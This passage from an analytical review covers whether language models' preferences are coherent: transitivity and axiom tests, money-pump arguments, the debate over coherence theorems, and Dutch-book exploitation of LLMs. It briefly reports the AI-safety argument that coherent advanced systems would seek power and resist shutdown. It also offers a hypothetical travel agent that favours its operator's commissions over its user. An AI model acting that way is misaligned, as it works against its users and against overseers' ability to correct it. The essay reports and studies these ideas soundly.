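A model can have very few circular preferences and still fail many of the ladder tests, because a single reversal fails a whole curve. The seven rungs of a ladder form 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triple with the outside statement. If 1% of such triples were circular, independently of one another, about 81% of curves would contain none and pass, which is close to the best score in Ajayi and colleagues' table. Similarly, we would expect an average pass rate of 59.5% if each of the six steps on a ladder went in the right direction about 92% of the time.

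The ladder test also counts reversals that aren't circular. Suppose a model picks the fourth rung over some statement 95% of the time, and the fifth rung 90% of the time. The model fails the test because the curve falls, but it still prefers both rungs to the statement, so its usual choices fit a single ranking. It has violated strong stochastic transitivity but not the weak version. In a fitted utility function, the dip would count as noise, and the function would still predict most of the model's choices.

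Neighbouring rungs on a ladder are also hard to separate. They differ in only one respect, so even a model with a good overall ranking is more likely to make mistakes between them than on easier comparisons. The list from Mazeika and colleagues contains many easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid impact, which even a crude ranking predicts correctly.

The two studies disagree about how model size relates to consistency, which differences in their samples may partly explain. Mazeika and colleagues included models with less than a billion parameters, which struggle with many tasks and so had a lot of room to improve. The smallest models Ajayi and colleagues tested have three and eight billion parameters and are already quite capable. Consistency could rise with capability up to some point and then depend mostly on how developers train a model. Testing this would require running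 the ladder test on a wider range of models from the same family.

The fitted utilities predict well which of two very different outcomes a model would choose. They predict less well whether a small improvement to an option will make the model more likely to choose it, and an agent that shops or negotiates for a user will often face choices between options that differ only slightly.

### Circular preferences between gambles

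*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, from 2023 and 2024, on five sets of gambles that psychologists had used with people. Tversky designed three of the sets in 1969 to lead people into circular preferences. One of these runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the odds improving and the prize shrinking at each step. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the small difference in odds and choose the bigger prize. But when comparing the first gamble with the last, the same person may notice the difference in odds and choose the last.

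Song and colleagues had each model choose between every pair of gambles in a set, in both orders and with ten random seeds. They wrote the gambles in six formats, giving the odds as fractions or percentages and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". This produced 60,000 choices.

The study ran two tests of transitivity for each model, set and format. One checked for weak stochastic transitivity, and the other checked whether the choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. A test counted as failed only when the choices were at least about three times as probable under a statistical model that allows circular preferences as under the transitive one. Only 11 of the 600 tests failed, and ten of those were tests of the mixture model. All 11 failures came from the versions that Meta had trained for conversation or for following instructions, seven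 of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

These figures suggest that the models are highly transitive, but a model that answers at random would also do well. If it picks each gamble half the time, its choices fit a mixture of rankings perfectly, because drawing a ranking at random before each choice would produce the same pattern. A model that always answers "Gamble 1" gives the same result once both orders are combined. This could explain why the base models, which were not trained as assistants, never failed. Their choices consistently fitted the mixture model best, as near-random answers would. The versions trained as assistants may have failed more often simply because they had firmer preferences.

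Song and colleagues suggest instead that the extra training made the models' answers more varied. To decide between the two explanations, a tester would need to know how far each model's choices were from 50%, because a transitivity test reveals little about a model whose choices are all close to 50%.

### Noise, several rankings or something else

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, from September 2026, tests whether random noise around a single ranking can explain the inconsistencies that remain. Seven open-weight models, from Qwen 2.5 14B (2024) to Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B (2026), compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. In the other two, they answered factual questions about the populations of US cities and the half-lives of radioactive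 isotopes.

The researchers measured how far the models' choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with simulated choices made from a single ranking with added noise. For nearly every model and task, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain. It remained when they held the prompt wording and the order of options fixed.

In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

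A statistically significant shortfall can still be small. With the wording and order fixed, the typical excess over noise ranged from 0.02 percentage points per triple, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to about 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. For GPT-OSS 20B on jokes, it was about one point. When the excess is that small, a single ranking can be a useful approximation.

The researchers then fitted a model in which the LLM switches between up to five rankings. In each ranking, item i has a score θᵢ, and the LLM picks i over j with probability

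α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)),

where α is the chance that it simply tosses a coin. With α at 0.2 and a score gap of 2, it picks the better item about 80% of the time. Allowing several rankings matched or improved the prediction of held-out choices in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

The table gives the effective number of rankings for three of the models. This number is 2 if an LLM uses two rankings equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90% of the time.

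| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model may produce several rankings without having several sets of values, although the paper calls an LLM a "parliament of thoughts". In a factual task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, almost level with New York, but 41st in its main one. The likely reason seems to be inconsistent knowledge rather than conflicting values. Some of the apparent disagreement on moral questions could have a similar source, such as reading the same description in different ways.

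A mixture of several rankings doesn't explain all the inconsistencies either. For Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking, yet the model's choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by about 3 percentage points more than noise would explain. Noise that affects some comparisons more than others, or affects related items together, could also produce such a pattern, and the method can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings.

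### Moral values and the effect of averaging

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, from November 2026, reports a test of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and had to say which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models, with 21 pairs in each set.

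The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to answering "1" or "2", instead of asking each question repeatedly. This avoided sampling noise, but prevented the models from reasoning before answering. It also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide these probabilities.

In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. A model that settled all 21 pairs by tossing a coin would produce a complete ranking only about 0.24% of the time, so the models' choices clearly had structure. But only eight sets (13%) followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90% for every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

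A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 sets (22%), which seems to conflict with the September study, where mixtures did well. The difference is probably due to the tests. The September study compared how closely models of choice predict the data, so small errors had little effect. The moral test checked whether the probabilities fit any mixture at all, so a small deviation could mean failure. For example, if a language model always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only 98% of the time, no mixture of rankings fits.

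The order of presentation had a large effect. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the violations. This count includes ranking changes as small as two neighbouring principles trading places, but some changes were large. At one severity level, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

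These instabilities disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a complete ranking that also fitted a mixture. They put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people did in an earlier experiment. But the average rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did.

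Mazeika and colleagues handled order effects by averaging over both orders of the options. Averaging reveals a real near-tie if a model picks the first option only when it has no firm preference, but it hides the conflict if the model picks the first option even when it would otherwise have a clear preference. They have evidence for the first case, since order effects became rare in larger models and averaging improved their predictions. The moral test shows that the second case also occurs. A tester should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average, particularly since a user usually sees the options in only one order.

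### The four axioms, with and without reasoning

Most of these studies focus on transitivity, but Tak and colleagues wrote tests for all four vNM axioms. They ran the tests on open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, most with four to eight billion parameters. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Prompting a model to act out an emotion, or altering its internal activity to produce one, lowered the scores modestly, and stronger interventions lowered them more.

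The tests differ in how much they demand:

- **Completeness.** The model chooses between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and then sees them in the opposite order. It fails if its answer changes or if it says it can't compare them, but it may answer "Indifferent".
- **Transitivity.** The model makes all three comparisons among three options. In one set, it can tell a lie that saves a life, stay silent and let the person die, or tell the truth, which also results in a death.
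- **Continuity.** The model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. It should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- **Independence.** The model should keep its preference between two lotteries after the tester mixes the same third lottery into both.

Only the first two tests leave the model free to choose by its own preferences. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain, so failing may mean that it can't follow the instruction. No finite list of choices can violate the continuity axiom, so the continuity test also checks something different from the axiom. A model that switched back and forth would still be inconsistent, because it would sometimes reject a better gamble after accepting a worse one.

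The independence test can't reveal the kind of violation Allais described because its choices are too easy. In the example, one option gives a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so the first is never worse than the second. Anyone who prefers more money to less will pick the first, including someone who makes the Allais choices. Failing the test is therefore a serious fault, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model would satisfy independence when the safer option has a lower average payoff.

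Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". Their results support this for the small models they tested, but applying it to every model that answers directly would be a stretch, since Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning did better on the ladders than most models did with reasoning.

### Prices that don't add up

Many AI agents will choose on behalf of a user who has described their wishes in words. Some systems ask an LLM to turn the description into dollar values, then pick the best offer. This works only if the values are consistent with one another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs for this consistency, using examples with flights, apartments and hotels.

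They asked for the same information in two ways. One question names an item and asks for the most the user would pay for it. The other names two offers with prices, and asks how much the price of the second would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If an item is worth U(x) to the user and costs p, the offer is worth U(x) − p, so the answer to the second question should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p],

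where the second offer is item y at price q.

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $180 for hotel A and $260 for hotel B, and that the rooms cost $150 and $200. A is worth $30 more than its price, and B is worth $60 more. If the model is asked to compare the hotels directly, its answer should be that B could cost another $30 before the traveller became indifferent. If its answer is that B would have to be $10 cheaper, its direct comparison favours A even though its valuations favour B. A booking agent using this model would choose a different hotel depending on which question its developer had used.

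Ford and colleagues also checked whether direct comparisons add up. If offer B is worth $30 more than offer A, and offer C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. This test is stricter than transitivity, because a model could rank the three offers consistently and still give amounts that don't add up.

Every question was repeated and the averages compared, so random variation in single answers can't explain a lasting gap. The averages showed large, persistent inconsistencies, especially between the two types of question. No single set of dollar values could reproduce the average answers.

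The standard here is stricter than the vNM axioms because subtracting the price from the value assumes that utility is linear in money. Someone with little money may not value an extra $50 the same way at every price, though this should make only a small difference for a hotel room. A more likely explanation is that a model treats the two questions differently. It may estimate a normal market price when asked for the most someone would pay, but weigh up features when asked to compare two offers. Tak and colleagues suggested something similar for the models whose buying prices were higher than their selling prices.

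The language model is estimating someone else's preferences, so these inconsistencies don't show that it has incoherent goals of its own. But if this preference model fits the user, at least some of the estimates must be wrong, and a system that uses them can't identify which ones.

### From stated preferences to actions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions about imaginary outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. A model's answers may be consistent with each other without having much influence on what it does.

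A model's answer can even contradict the reasoning that precedes it. When Tak and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and decided to answer "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred the $30. A tester who saw only the answer would record a sensible preference for more money.

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, though the answers were still statements rather than actions. They then checked how often the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The rate rose with model size and exceeded 60% for the largest models. That is well above chance if there are many possible answers, but in a substantial share of cases the model named something other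 than its apparent favourite.

Training can also change a model's stated preferences without making its open answers match them more often. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But it named its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%.

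In their most widely discussed result, they calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. The calculation assumes that the utility of saving N lives is a ln(N) + b, with a and b estimated separately for each country. Under this formula, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, so a fairly small difference in utility between two countries can produce a large exchange rate. The ratio describes GPT-4o's answers to comparison questions, and it doesn't establish that GPT-4o would make that trade if it were, for example, allocating medical supplies.

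## Is an agent that breaks the axioms making a mistake?

Language models often violate the expected-utility axioms, but this is a fault only if an agent has some reason to satisfy them. The usual reason given is that violating them can expose the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that it finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. An agent that loses money this way has done badly by its own standards, so the argument doesn't depend on which goals are good.

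### Pumping an agent with circular preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job candidate in 1955 and three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth more to them than an extra $500. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them than the better title. They start with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap.

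| Offer | Gives up | Gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

After three swaps, the candidate is back to the original contract with $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again. The candidate could avoid this by never paying to swap, but Gustafsson assumes that anyone who really prefers one option to another would pay at least a little to get it.

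A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by working backwards. At the third offer, they would pay to swap B for A. So if they accept the second offer, they will end up with A and have paid $60, while if they refuse it, they will keep C and have paid $20. They prefer C to A, so they refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer then means getting C for $20, which they are happy to do. If the dean planned four offers, the same reasoning would lead the candidate to refuse the first one.

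The dean's scheme therefore works only on someone who doesn't foresee it, and losing to a better-informed trader doesn't show that someone's preferences are bad. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers, which the candidate again knows in advance. The sequence ends as soon as the candidate accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
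| 1 | Keeps A and pays $20 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Swaps A for B, free | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Swaps A for C, free | Keeps A and pays nothing |

At the third offer, the candidate would take C. At the second, they are therefore choosing between B and C, and they would take B. At the first, they are choosing between B and A minus $20. They would pay $20 to have A instead of B, so they accept. They have now paid $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. They pay because they can predict their later choices, so foresight doesn't help. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the victim pays more than $1,000,000.

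Working backwards is open to question because it can require an agent to trust its future judgment even after it has made an irrational choice. This sequence mostly avoids the problem because the recommended choice always ends the offers, so the candidate only needs to expect to be rational for as long as they have been rational so far.

The candidate could still object that "A, bought for $20 when I could have had it free" is a worse outcome than "A minus $20", and refuse to pay on those grounds. This redescribes the outcomes, just as adding regret does in the Allais case, and allowing such redescriptions would excuse any sequence of choices. Gustafsson rules out the objection by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. The argument therefore depends on a view about what an agent may reasonably care about, which the axioms don't provide.

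It also needs a premise about situations that may never arise, since few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that being rational shouldn't depend on which offers happen to come along. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which we call a state of mind irrational because it leads to bad choices. But the same state of mind might lead to good choices in more common situations. A possible loss does show that something is wrong with circular preferences, but it doesn't show how much an agent who has them will lose.

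### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. It rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent prefers neither of two options, even after a small improvement to one of them. Suppose A is a week in Rome, B is a week in the mountains, and A+ is the week in Rome with a $50 voucher. The agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B.

Suppose this agent starts with A+. It is willing to swap A+ for B, and then B for A. If it makes both swaps, it has lost the voucher and gained nothing.

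Unlike the job candidate, this agent won't necessarily lose. It could just as well have kept A+ or stayed with B, so a trader who tries this may only swap one holiday for another.

EJT proposes a rule that removes even the chance of a loss. The agent never chooses anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it keeps B rather than trading it for A. This doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

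EJT proves that this holds for any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance and works backwards. Such an agent gives up its current options only if some later outcome is no worse than any of them, so the rule always leaves it something to choose. The rule also never makes it pass up an option it prefers to one that is still allowed. If it did, then by transitivity the allowed option would also be worse than something the agent had turned down, so the rule would forbid that option too.

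John Wentworth suggested a simpler rule, under which the agent trades only for something strictly better. This also prevents the loss, but the agent can miss gains. An agent that starts with A and could swap it for B, then B for A+, would refuse the first swap and never get the voucher.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent starts with the week in Rome, and its gap is wide enough that a $20 difference either way doesn't settle the choice between Rome and the mountains. As before, the sequence ends if the agent accepts an offer.

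| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome, minus $10 | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Rome, minus $20 | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | The mountains | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | The mountains, minus $10 | Rome, with nothing paid |

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent doesn't give up a sure option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers. The agent might choose either option at offer 4, so refusing offer 3 could leave it with the mountains minus $10, which is worse than the mountains, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers. It would therefore accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between Rome minus $20 and the mountains, and the agent might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could leave it with Rome minus $20, so it pays $10 to keep Rome, which it could have kept for free.

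EJT's rule also protects the agent from this money pump. After refusing Rome minus $10, the agent would never accept Rome minus $20, and after refusing the mountains, it would never accept the mountains minus $10. It can therefore refuse every offer without risk.

The disagreement is about whether to accept what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that only options still available can affect whether a choice is rational. Gustafsson regards an option the agent has already turned down as a sunk cost, while EJT's rule makes the agent take it into account. Hammond's argument for the independence axiom depends on nearly the same premise, which Machina rejected. Anyone who accepts Machina's defence of the Allais choices can therefore defend preferential gaps in the same way.

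### What the rule costs

One commenter on EJT's essay objects that an agent following the rule needs memory to keep track of what it has turned down, and might have better uses for that memory. The commenter also doubts that the rule would protect an agent whose opponents control its options, since a sheep, for example, can't turn down being eaten by a wolf.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argues that an agent with such a memory will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. For example, an agent that has given up A+ for B will refuse to swap B for A, as if it preferred B. But this apparent preference depends on the order of the offers. A second copy of the agent that had accepted Rome in exchange for the mountains with a voucher would refuse to swap Rome for the mountains. A user running both copies would get different holidays, even though the agents have the same instructions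 and preferences. That may not matter to the user, who presumably finds both holidays acceptable, but it makes the agents harder to predict.

Unexpected changes in the options are another problem. Suppose the agent gives up A+ for B and the mountain hotel then closes, leaving only the plain week in Rome or no holiday. The rule forbids both because they are worse than A+. A sensible agent would make an exception and go to Rome, ending up $50 worse off than if it had never traded. EJT's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the agent knows in advance what will be on offer. EJT would blame the loss on missing information, which is a fair defence of the agent's preferences. But real agents rarely know what offers are coming, so they need a more complicated rule than the one in the proof.

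### Are there any coherence theorems?

EJT's essay mainly addresses an argument that has been common in AI safety for about fifteen years. Proponents of the argument claim that theorems show an agent can be exploited, or can otherwise lose something it values for nothing, unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. They reason that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't let that happen, so these systems will act like expected-utility maximisers. They often also conclude that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

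EJT replies that no such theorem exists, and goes through the ones that people usually cite.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when they maximise expected utility | It isn't about exploitation |
| Dutch book theorem | Beliefs avoid sure losses exactly when they obey the laws of probability | It doesn't restrict preferences |
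| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't restrict preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being worse in some cases and better in none exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money-pump arguments therefore need further premises, such as Decision-Tree Separability, to show that an agent that breaks an axiom can be exploited. Those premises are open to dispute.

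EJT adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so without completeness, money pumps establish none of the axioms. This is right about the axioms as stated, but Gustafsson points out that the argument against circular strict preferences doesn't need completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore still has reason to avoid preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump for continuity.

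Some replies to EJT are about terminology. One critic says the essay's title is like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. EJT accepts a looser use of "coherence theorem", as long as people don't use it to reach the old conclusion.

The same critic asks for a concrete example of a highly capable and useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't look foolish. Another commenter suggests three: a system for which ranking every possible trade would take too much computation, one that has learned to imitate human preferences, including their gaps, and one that takes a default action in situations unlike those it was trained on. All three are plausible, though the last might just have a strong preference for its default action.

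A more serious reply is that decision theory is only about behaviour. If an agent follows EJT's rule consistently, we can describe its behaviour as maximising something, whatever goes on inside it. EJT answers that the argument is then useless for prediction. Consider an agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, we can expect it to notice the loss and stop. If it likes going round in circles, it has no reason to stop. To predict what it will do, we have to specify what its preferences are about, and once we do, it could have preferential gaps between those things.

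There is at least one result of the kind that EJT says doesn't exist. According to *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Stuart Armstrong showed that an agent is immune to a generalised money pump exactly when it satisfies all the vNM axioms except continuity. If EJT's proof is correct, Armstrong's premises must exclude agents that take past options into account, so the disagreement is again about whether agents may do that.

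### Choosing a successor

Another argument for expected utility doesn't involve trades or money. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* imagines a leader who has to appoint a successor without knowing what situation the successor will face, only how likely each one is. It places two conditions on the leader:

- **Consequentialism.** The leader's choice depends only on the list of lotteries on offer.
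- **Reflective stability.** If one of the candidates would get the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice gives the same results as appointing that candidate.

A leader who fails the second condition hands over to someone who behaves differently, so the first leader's way of choosing doesn't last. The theorem shows that, for finite sets of outcomes and actions, leaders who meet the first condition also meet the second if and only if they maximise expected utility.

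The Allais choices show how a leader can fail. Suppose there is an 11% chance that the successor will choose between $1 million for certain and K, the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. The leader would take the certain million. Appointing someone who would do the same gives an 11% chance of $1 million, which is lottery C. Appointing someone who would take K gives a 10% chance of $5 million, which is lottery D. A leader who prefers D to C therefore appoints someone who would not choose as the leader would.

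The theorem also applies to some agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose a leader has no preference between Rome and the mountains and always takes whichever comes first on the list. Given the list "Rome, mountains", the leader goes to Rome. But the leader also appoints the first candidate on a list of successors, even if that candidate would choose the mountains.

An agent that follows EJT's rule fails the first condition, because its choices depend on what it has turned down before, so the result does not apply to it. Even agents that meet the conditions may violate continuity. They maximise one utility function, use a second only to break ties, and so on. No gain in a later function can therefore make up for even a tiny loss in an earlier one.

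People rarely appoint their own successors, as the essay acknowledges. It suggests that choosing a thought or a plan might resemble choosing one's future self, but also gives reasons to doubt the comparison. For example, a thinking agent has to work out its lotteries, while the leader is given them. The comparison fits better for an AI agent that delegates tasks to other agents, since it may literally have to choose who will act in situations it can't foresee.

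The case against circular preferences is therefore much stronger than the case against gaps in preferences. An agent with circular preferences can protect itself only by redescribing its outcomes or refusing to let its preferences guide its choices, since working backwards doesn't help. An agent with gaps only has to remember what it turned down, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

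### What inconsistency costs people

An inconsistency that could harm an agent may not do so in practice. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence of such harm. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and intransitive choice showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular preferences.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which someone chooses one lottery ticket over another but puts a higher price on the ticket they rejected. Suppose a woman would choose ticket A over ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and then buy A back for $3. She ends up with no ticket and $2 less.

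Of 1,036 articles on this subject, only four tested whether people lose money in this way. In all four, being exploited substantially reduced either the number of reversals or their cost. In one experiment, the share of choices that were reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after nine. In another, a group went from 55 reversals to one after three exploitative trades. In a third, reversals were no less frequent afterwards, but their average cost fell by 39%.

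The searches found little on other kinds of inconsistency. Some negotiation studies linked framing to outcomes, but the outcomes were mostly students' course grades. None of 200 publications on menu independence showed that violating it left people worse off. Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look, an experiment in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke a law of probability.

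In 2011, Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave 72 problems to more than 800 people. Those who violated time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who didn't, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for income, success at school and attitudes to risk.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency could be harmful despite the lack of evidence. Most of the studies never measured harm, perhaps because researchers took it for granted. The evidence suggests that people who lose money through an inconsistency soon learn to avoid it or to lose less, at least in simple experiments where the loss is easy to see.

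### Exploiting language models

That reassurance may not apply to language models. A model that starts every session afresh can't learn from a loss in the previous one, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper tested models for this kind of weakness in *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025). According to Andrews, they used the models' incoherent probabilities to build sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and the models' intransitive preferences to build series of trades that extract money. They also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards instead of retraining them. Their work shows that such inconsistencies can be exploited in principle, but how much an exploiter could earn depends on how large the inconsistency is and whether the model can trade.

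*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the loss for beliefs about share prices. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 14 related questions for each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date. Betting against its answers would have guaranteed an average profit of about 21 cents per $100 staked. The profit was at least 0.1% of the stake in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 1% in six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the answers really were incoherent, but modest trading fees would take most of the profit.

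The loss may be larger if the exploiter asks about the same event in several ways, much as the framing experiments did. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were almost coherent within a single question format, by a criterion set in advance, but they could still give conflicting probabilities for two phrasings of one question.

### Coherent agents with bad goals or false beliefs

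An agent can be immune to exploitation and still be bad at its job. An AI travel agent that always books whichever hotel pays its operator the highest commission can have complete and transitive preferences, and no trader could use it as a money pump. Its user would be better off with an agent that looked for good hotels, even if it sometimes wavered between two.

Consistent beliefs can also be false. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. As Arkes and colleagues describe the study, 125 academics, almost all economists, estimated how common the disease is and how accurate the test is. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to check whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another, and compared the estimates with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist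 had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs about the test didn't explain who had taken it, so the study can't show that more accurate beliefs would have changed their decisions.

Arkes and colleagues also give an example in which coherent but false beliefs were disastrous. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. A trader could make a small sure profit from that person, but a health minister with those beliefs would have provided the drugs.

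## When would a different standard give a different verdict?

An agent that breaks the expected-utility axioms may be consistently following another rule. Economists and philosophers have defended several such rules as norms for rational choice. In most everyday decisions, these rules lead to the same option as expected utility. They can lead to a different one when the agent doesn't know the probabilities, when it cares especially about the worst outcomes, when its choice is evidence about what it will get, or when working out the best option takes more effort than it is worth.

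### Bets with unknown probabilities

STEER's question on ambiguity aversion uses an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before someone draws a ball, an agent makes two choices. The first is between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it's black. The second is between winning $100 if it's red or yellow and winning $100 if it's black or yellow.

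Most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. The first bet implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the opposite, because both options in the second choice win on yellow. No set of probabilities fits both choices, so they violate subjective expected utility (SEU).

Ellsberg thought that reasonable people could choose this way. One rule that allows it is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. An agent that follows this rule has a set of probability estimates instead of just one. It values each option at the lowest expected utility that any of these estimates gives, and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1, nothing has a utility of 0, and the agent takes seriously any number of black balls, b, from 0 to 60.

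| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30/90 | 1/3 |
| Black | b/90 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | (90 − b)/90 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 60/90 | 2/3 |

The agent bets on red, then on black or yellow. It would make the same bets if it considered only numbers from 20 to 40, because the worst-case probability of winning would then be 2/9 for black and 5/9 for red or yellow.

Maxmin relaxes the independence axiom. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. It then wins with probability 1/3 however many balls are black. The agent values a bet on either colour alone at 0, so it is indifferent between the two bets, and independence would make it indifferent between either bet and the coin toss. But it values the coin toss at 1/3. Howard Raiffa used this example in 1961 to argue against ambiguity aversion, since an agent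 that is free to pick its colour can turn unknown odds into known ones and so has no reason to avoid them.

New information causes a more serious problem. Suppose the agent has bet on black or yellow and then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each of its estimates in the usual way, the worst-case chance is 0 for black and 1/3 for red. It would then swap its bet for the one on red or yellow, which it had rejected. If it foresees this, it may pay to avoid hearing about the ball, which is awkward for an agent whose job includes gathering information. On the other hand, an agent with almost no evidence would have to make up a precise probability to satisfy SEU, and planning for the worst plausible case is a sensible precaution when a bad result would be a disaster.

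### How each standard would mark a language model

Tak and colleagues tested LLMs on a simpler choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in unknown proportion. The model won a prize, such as $30, if the ball drawn from its chosen urn was red. Most of the models picked the urn with the known mix almost every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. One version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options, which isn't a reason to choose under any standard.

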